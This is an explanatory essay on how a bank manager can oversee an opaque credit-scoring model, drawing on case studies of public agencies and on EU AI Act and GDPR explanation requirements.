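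Suppose the bank tests a scorecard and an opaque model on 10,000 past loans, and both approve the same number. Of the loans the scorecard approves, 310 had defaulted, compared with 300 of those the opaque model approves. At an average loss of £5,000 per default, the scorecard would cost the bank £50,000 more, but the bank might recover that by spending less on complaints and investigations. If 400 of the scorecard's approved loans had defaulted, it would cost £500,000 more than the opaque model, and 100 more borrowers would have debts they could not repay.

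In the same year, the philosopher Alex John London argued against making explanation a condition of use. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and medicine relies on trials to show that a treatment is safe and effective. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues argued that current methods of explaining AI cannot reassure a doctor about an individual decision, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead. The experiments described earlier give this view some support, since people who could read a model's weights still followed its absurd price for an apartment.

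Validating a credit model is harder than testing a drug, because a hospital can follow up the patients in both groups of a trial, while a lender has repayment records only for the applicants it accepted. Using an interpretable model, as Rudin recommends, doesn't remove this difficulty. Whichever kind of model a manager chooses, she still has to compare scores with repayments for each group of borrowers.

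### The toy animal that passed as a signed document

In an approach called envelopment, an organisation limits an opaque system's inputs, tasks and outputs so that people can use it safely without a full explanation. Factories apply the same idea to robots. Engineers mark out the area that a robot's arm can reach, called its work envelope, and keep people out of it so that the robot does not need to recognise them. Asatiani and colleagues use five kinds of limit from a 2020 article by the philosopher Scott Robbins to describe the work of the Danish Business Authority.

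The authority has about 700 employees and keeps a register of about 809,000 companies. Its data scientists built models for tasks such as checking company registrations and annual statements for mistakes and fraud. Asatiani and colleagues studied eight of these projects, mainly through interviews between 2018 and 2020. One researcher also spent about every other working day at the authority.

One model checked whether a document had a signature. When an outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, it classified the picture as a signed document. The model had been trained only on black-and-white documents, so its output for anything else was unpredictable. The data scientists added a filter that removes pictures of anything other than a paper document, instead of training the model on toys. The table shows the authority's other limits, with invented equivalents for the loan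 desk.

| What the organisation limits | Danish Business Authority | Loan desk |
|---|---|---|
| Where the system works (boundary) | A filter keeps pictures of other objects away from the signature model | Applications with irregular income go straight to the officer |
| Training data | Staff retrain models at times they choose, and no model learns continuously from new cases | The bank asks how many farm loans the supplier used before it accepts an update |
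| Inputs | Staff found a way to rotate poor photographs of identity documents so that software could read them | The entry screen rejects a monthly income far below a twelfth of the yearly total |
| Outputs | Models give recommendations, often with a probability, and a case worker decides | The model can approve an application or refer it, but cannot refuse it |
| Purpose (function) | The researchers saw no discussion of this limit, probably because regulations already fixed each system's purpose | The bank does not use the scores to choose customers for other products |

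People have to maintain these limits. Case workers, who know the subject matter, proposed most of the projects and evaluated the models. They could also change the threshold at which some models flagged a case, or "mute" a model. When one model's output became useless, they muted it, and the data scientists withdrew and retrained it. Retraining took a lot of staff time, but it made people discuss what they wanted the model to find. Some departments wanted more cases exactly like an earlier fraud. A case worker objected that many bakeries had once committed fraud, but the people behind them had since moved into other trades, so it no longer made sense to look for bakeries.

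The limits also let the authority use more accurate models that it could not explain. If a company asks why the authority rejected its document, a case worker can reply that she looked at it and found no signature. She doesn't need to know how the neural network reached the same result.

A loan officer can't check a default risk of 9 per cent in this way, because nothing in the file shows whether the applicant will repay. The authority's best safeguard therefore can't be used for the score, although the limits on inputs and outputs can. Those limits also add work. If the model can no longer refuse anyone, the officer must also review the 180 applications in every 1,000 that it used to refuse, which raises her caseload from 120 to 300.

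Asatiani and colleagues show that a real organisation can work this way, but not how many errors the limits prevented. They had no similar agency without such limits to compare it with, and they could not study long-term effects. The authority also paid half the cost of one researcher's doctorate. Asatiani and colleagues advise managers to look hard for a readable model before setting limits around an opaque one.

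### Rounds that nobody made

To set sensible limits, data scientists need to know how the work happens, and the people doing the work need to know roughly what the model can do. *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues, 2025) examines how organisations bring this knowledge together, using 15 interviews about three systems. One predicted which taxpayers would fall into debt to an Australian state, and another identified emergency patients at risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The third checked safety documents from about 80,000 new contractors a year at an American conglomerate.

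They describe six possible gaps in knowledge between data scientists, domain experts, the model and the reality of the work. People closed some of these gaps by explaining things to each other before the software produced any explanations. For example, tax staff taught data scientists what happens after each unpaid notice, and data scientists taught tax staff that a 90 per cent probability of debt was not a good enough reason to send a letter automatically.

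The sepsis project shows why a manager should check the routine as well as the model. The designers planned to add the system to an existing safeguard, in which nurses were supposed to walk round the waiting area regularly and look for changes in patients. During development, they found that the nurses were too busy to make these rounds. An oversight plan that relied on the rounds would have seemed sound to a manager who had not checked whether they happened.

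Experts also learned about their own mistakes. At the conglomerate, one specialist had written the criteria for judging contractors' documents. She compared her assessments with an early model's in a blind test and found errors in her own. The tax agency learned that some people under 35 had probably never received its letters because their addresses were out of date. It switched to email, and more of them paid on time.

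Some explanations were less complete than they seemed. The tax model combined a neural network with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Staff could see which features mattered to the forest, but the neural network also contributed to the prediction and may have relied on different features. The three projects lack comparison groups, so the interviews cannot show how much the explanations improved decisions.

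### Changing the question the officer has to answer

Sometimes the bank can reduce the need for explanations by changing the work. *Creating meaningful work in the age of AI* (2023) argues that organisations should minimise this need because demands for explanation can make predictions less accurate. It proposes designing tasks on sociotechnical principles to achieve this.

A loan officer who has to judge whether a risk of 9 per cent is right needs to know a lot about the model. If the bank instead asks her to check the income on the form against the bank statements, she doesn't need to know anything about it. That check would have caught the error when a clerk entered £400 for a farmer who earned £3,000 a month. Someone else would still have to test whether the model treats farm incomes badly even when they are entered correctly.

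Managers could also divide the work more sharply between AI and staff. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises an editorial by Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, who think radiologists working alongside AI don't know when to trust it over their own judgement. They propose three arrangements. The AI system can do the first part of a job, such as gathering a patient's history, before the radiologist interprets the images. The radiologist can interpret the images first and leave the report to the system. Or the hospital can assign some whole cases to the system, some to a radiologist and some to both.

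The loan desk with referrals already divides cases between the model and staff, so nobody is there to notice when the model is wrong about a case it classifies as clear. Rajpurkar and Topol propose that hospitals test their arrangements in pilot programmes.

### Stepping in without switching off

A manager who can only leave a system running or shut it down will probably leave it running too long. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) wants designers to provide options between these two. He defines an intervention as a temporary change to an automated system's behaviour, after which it resumes normal operation.

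Herrmann's example is the brake assistant in a lorry, which may brake unnecessarily when cars join a motorway in front of it. Some drivers switch it off at these places and forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the assistant briefly and then signalled its return would prevent them from forgetting. Herrmann distinguishes six levels of intervention by the mental effort they require. The table applies these levels to the loan desk.

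| Level | What the person does | Example at the loan desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects a decision until new information arrives | The officer holds a farmer's refusal until he sends his annual accounts |
| 2 | Changes the decision in one case | She approves him |
| 3 | Changes data or a rule for one case | She replaces £400 with £3,000 and runs the model again |
| 4 | Changes data or a rule to see what happens | She tries several incomes to find where the result changes |
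| 5 | Changes how the system handles a type of case for a time | She has all farm applications sent to her until the bank corrects the income field |
| 6 | Changes several connected cases, allowing for side effects | She holds every application from one mill's suppliers, knowing that this will delay work at head office |

Frequent interventions of the same kind suggest that the system needs a permanent change. If the officer corrects a farmer's income once a year, the bank can leave the model as it is, but if she does it every week, the bank should fix the entry screen. The bank can see this pattern only if it records each intervention and the reason for it.

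Interventions can also show how reliable a system is. In another of Herrmann's examples, a plant operator ignores a warning that a pump is about to fail, but keeps a spare ready while she waits to see whether the warning was right. A bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants just above its risk limit and see how many repay. The bank would have to accept some losses, and some borrowers might end up with debts they could not afford.

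Herrmann derived the six levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and has not tested them. They seem useful for checking what a supplier's product allows. They do not show how much intervention improves results, and an officer who can easily change any decision may also overturn correct ones.

### When approval comes before the work

Agentic systems make it harder for managers to know when to step in. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from six German agencies about how they oversee digital projects. Separate units for matters such as data protection and security reviewed projects in response to specific events, such as the use of a new kind of data. These units could veto a project, and some teams scaled back their plans before approaching them. The agencies did not generally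 treat oversight as a continuing task after approval.

Periodic committee review suits a program that does the same thing every day better than an agent that chooses its own next step. If the loan desk's agent takes 200 actions a day, it will take 4,000 between committee meetings held 20 working days apart. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that some oversight has to move to the departments that use the agents, while a central unit still coordinates it and carries out tests and audits. They also recommend separate tools for technical teams and subject experts, since a list of software errors means little to a loan officer.

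Their own interviews suggest a difficulty with this plan. Officials described staff who already had heavy workloads and saw supervising imperfect software as another burden. If the bank gives the clerk the agent's log but no time to read it, nobody will be overseeing the agent. All six officials had taken a course that one of the researchers coordinated, and the interviews did not test the proposed arrangement.

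### When the reviewer takes the blame

All these designs leave some decisions to a person, but her signature does not prove oversight. Suppose a bank officer has to confirm the 180 refusals in every 1,000 applications, and 20 of them are wrong. To correct one, she needs time to open the documents, information that reveals the mistake, the authority to reverse the refusal and a reason to disagree. If she has each of these for 80 per cent of the wrong refusals, independently of the others, she will correct about eight of the 20 (0.8⁴, or 41 per cent).

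Perfect information would raise this only to about ten. If she must justify reversals but not confirmations, and so has enough reason to disagree in only 20 per cent of cases, she will correct about two. The conditions may tend to fail on the same files, in which case she would correct more than these figures suggest. Even so, a better explanation of the score improves only one of the four conditions.

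The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, which protects its reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although a light on their control panel had misled them about a valve. The officer who accepted the farmer's preselected refusal could be blamed in the same way.

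A team leader at the Danish Business Authority said that the authority may have to defend a decision to dissolve a company in court. Because a case worker always makes the final decision, the law requires the authority to document only that person's reasoning, but he said the authority also wanted to be able to explain the model's part. It is reasonable to hold these case workers responsible because they can see a missing signature and mute a bad model. The same rule would be unfair to someone who had no practical way to check the model's recommendation.

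Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, has proposed moving from human oversight to institutional oversight. According to the forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an institution would have to justify and evaluate its use of a system, and its plan would need democratic review and approval. A bank has no electorate, but it could require its risk committee to show that the desk's reviewers catch mistakes before relying on them as a safeguard.

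The committee could estimate how often officers catch wrong recommendations by adding invented applications to their ordinary queues over three months, 60 with wrong recommendations and some with correct ones. If officers caught 45 of the 60, the estimated rate would be 75 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The committee would also need to count the correct recommendations that officers overturned, since an officer who rejected every recommendation would catch every mistake.

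### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes a system's provider (here, the supplier) from its deployer (here, the bank), and treats AI for credit assessment as high-risk. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

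Article 14 does not ban opaque models or require a complete explanation of every score, and it does not define "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to set a standard for effective oversight, or for judging whether an overseer has recognised her own automation bias. A supplier can put a warning about this bias on the screen, but the bank decides how long the officer has to review a case, such as 90 seconds or ten minutes.

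Article 26 requires the bank to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the text reproduced in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. As far as the bank controls the input data, it must also make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. This duty could well apply to an income field that misrepresents farmers. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers. This seems more relevant to a system that schedules or assesses the clerk than to one that scores customers.

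Article 86 gives applicants the right to ask the bank for an explanation if such a decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 86*). The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A list of feature attributions would probably not be enough, because it leaves out the cut-off and the officer's part. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions, including those about credit.

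An older right, in Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic behind significant decisions that an organisation makes about them by purely automated means. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment.

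The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. A complex formula would not meet this requirement. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

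| Provision | Who must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly the supplier | 2 December 2027 for credit assessment |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The bank | 2 December 2027 for credit assessment |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The bank | Apparently 2 August 2026, but open to dispute |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for the automated decision | 25 May 2018 |

The dates for Articles 14 and 26 changed in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses whose rules moved from August 2026 to December 2027. It is less clear whether the date for Article 86 changed. An Austrian government guide, the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), had given that date as 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*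 explains that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their dates.

On that reading, applicants can already use Article 86. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying them, so a bank could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. For applications that the loan desk's system refuses without an officer, the GDPR right is probably more important for now. That could change too, because the EU was still negotiating amendments to the GDPR when White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

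### What the manager should be able to show

To show an auditor that someone is overseeing the loan desk's model, the manager would need records of how the model and the staff perform. The manual and a chart of SHAP values would not be enough. The case for keeping some of these records is stronger than for others, and a legal duty to take a measure is not evidence that it works.

| What she should be able to show | Example | What supports it |
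|---|---|---|
| The model predicts well for each group | Farmers' scores compared with their repayments | **Evidence.** Good average or published results can hide poor local ones, and only outcomes reveal this |
| Reviewers catch mistakes at their normal pace | Results from the 60 invented applications | **Evidence for the need**, since experiments and field studies show that people can miss a system's errors. The test itself is a recommendation |
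| Reviewers have time and authority | Minutes available per file, and reversals that took effect | **Evidence and law.** Field studies describe staff who saw errors but could not correct them, and Article 26 requires authority and support |
| The bank can explain a refusal | The figures used, the cut-off, the officer's part and a change that would have reversed the result | **Law.** An explanation may still fail to help the applicant |
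| The system works within set limits | Rejected inputs, and applications sent straight to the officer | **Recommended**, with one detailed case study but no count of errors prevented |
| Staff can intervene temporarily | A log with reasons and end dates | **Recommended**, on the basis of design theory |
| Someone oversees agents continuously | Named staff, the hours set aside and the problems they found | **Recommended**, with support from six interviews |

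She could begin with the invented applications, because she can use them without the supplier's cooperation or access to the model's code. If officers miss most of the mistakes, she should find out whether they lacked time, information, authority or a reason to disagree before buying software that gives them longer explanations.
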